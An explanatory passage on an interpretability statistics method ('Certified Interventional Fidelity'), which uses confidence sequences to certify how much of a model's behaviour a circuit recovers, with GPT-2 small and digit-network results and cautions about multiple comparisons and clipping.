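Circuit scores vary from prompt to prompt, and researchers often look at results while an experiment is still running. If they stop when the results look good, an ordinary confidence interval will be too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so a researcher can check them after every test and stop at any time.

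The first step is to write the score as an average over two stated distributions, one for the prompts and one for the interventions. The second is to compute an interval around the measured average. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard interval with 95% confidence and a fixed sample of n tests has a half-width of

√(ln(2/0.05) ÷ 2n)

With 2,000 tests, the half-width is 0.03. The simplest version that allows constant checking has a larger half-width, 0.07. A better version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, had a half-width of about 0.005 in tests on GPT-2 small.

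Those tests took the outputs of 3 to 13 heads from runs on normal indirect object prompts and restored them in runs on altered prompts. The circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour on average. With the better intervals, Asiaee could certify that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% after 102 tests and at least 95% after 357. With the simple intervals, certifying 90% took 1,875 tests and certifying 95% took more than 2,000.

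The method also shows how much a score depends on the choice of intervention. Asiaee cut a layer in a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256, swapped some of the remaining units' activations between images in both networks, and counted how often the two networks gave the same answer. One reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each number is accurate for its own swap probability, so Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

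The guarantee applies to one claim chosen in advance. A researcher who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one needs a correction, such as dividing the 5% error rate by 144. Someone who tries zero, mean and resample ablation and reports whichever gives the highest score also needs a correction.

The intervals also need scores within fixed limits, so Asiaee clips recoveries to between 0 and 100%. This discards the kind of out-of-range result that Miller and colleagues found when they changed the ablation method. A circuit that recovers 150% on half its prompts and 50% on the other half averages 100% without clipping and 75% with it.

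Asiaee says the method solves only the problem of estimating a quantity from limited data. It doesn't show whether the quantity reflects the mechanism. In the toy network with the silent unit, more tests would narrow the interval around a mean-ablation error of 9.25, but 9 of that would still come from the silent unit.
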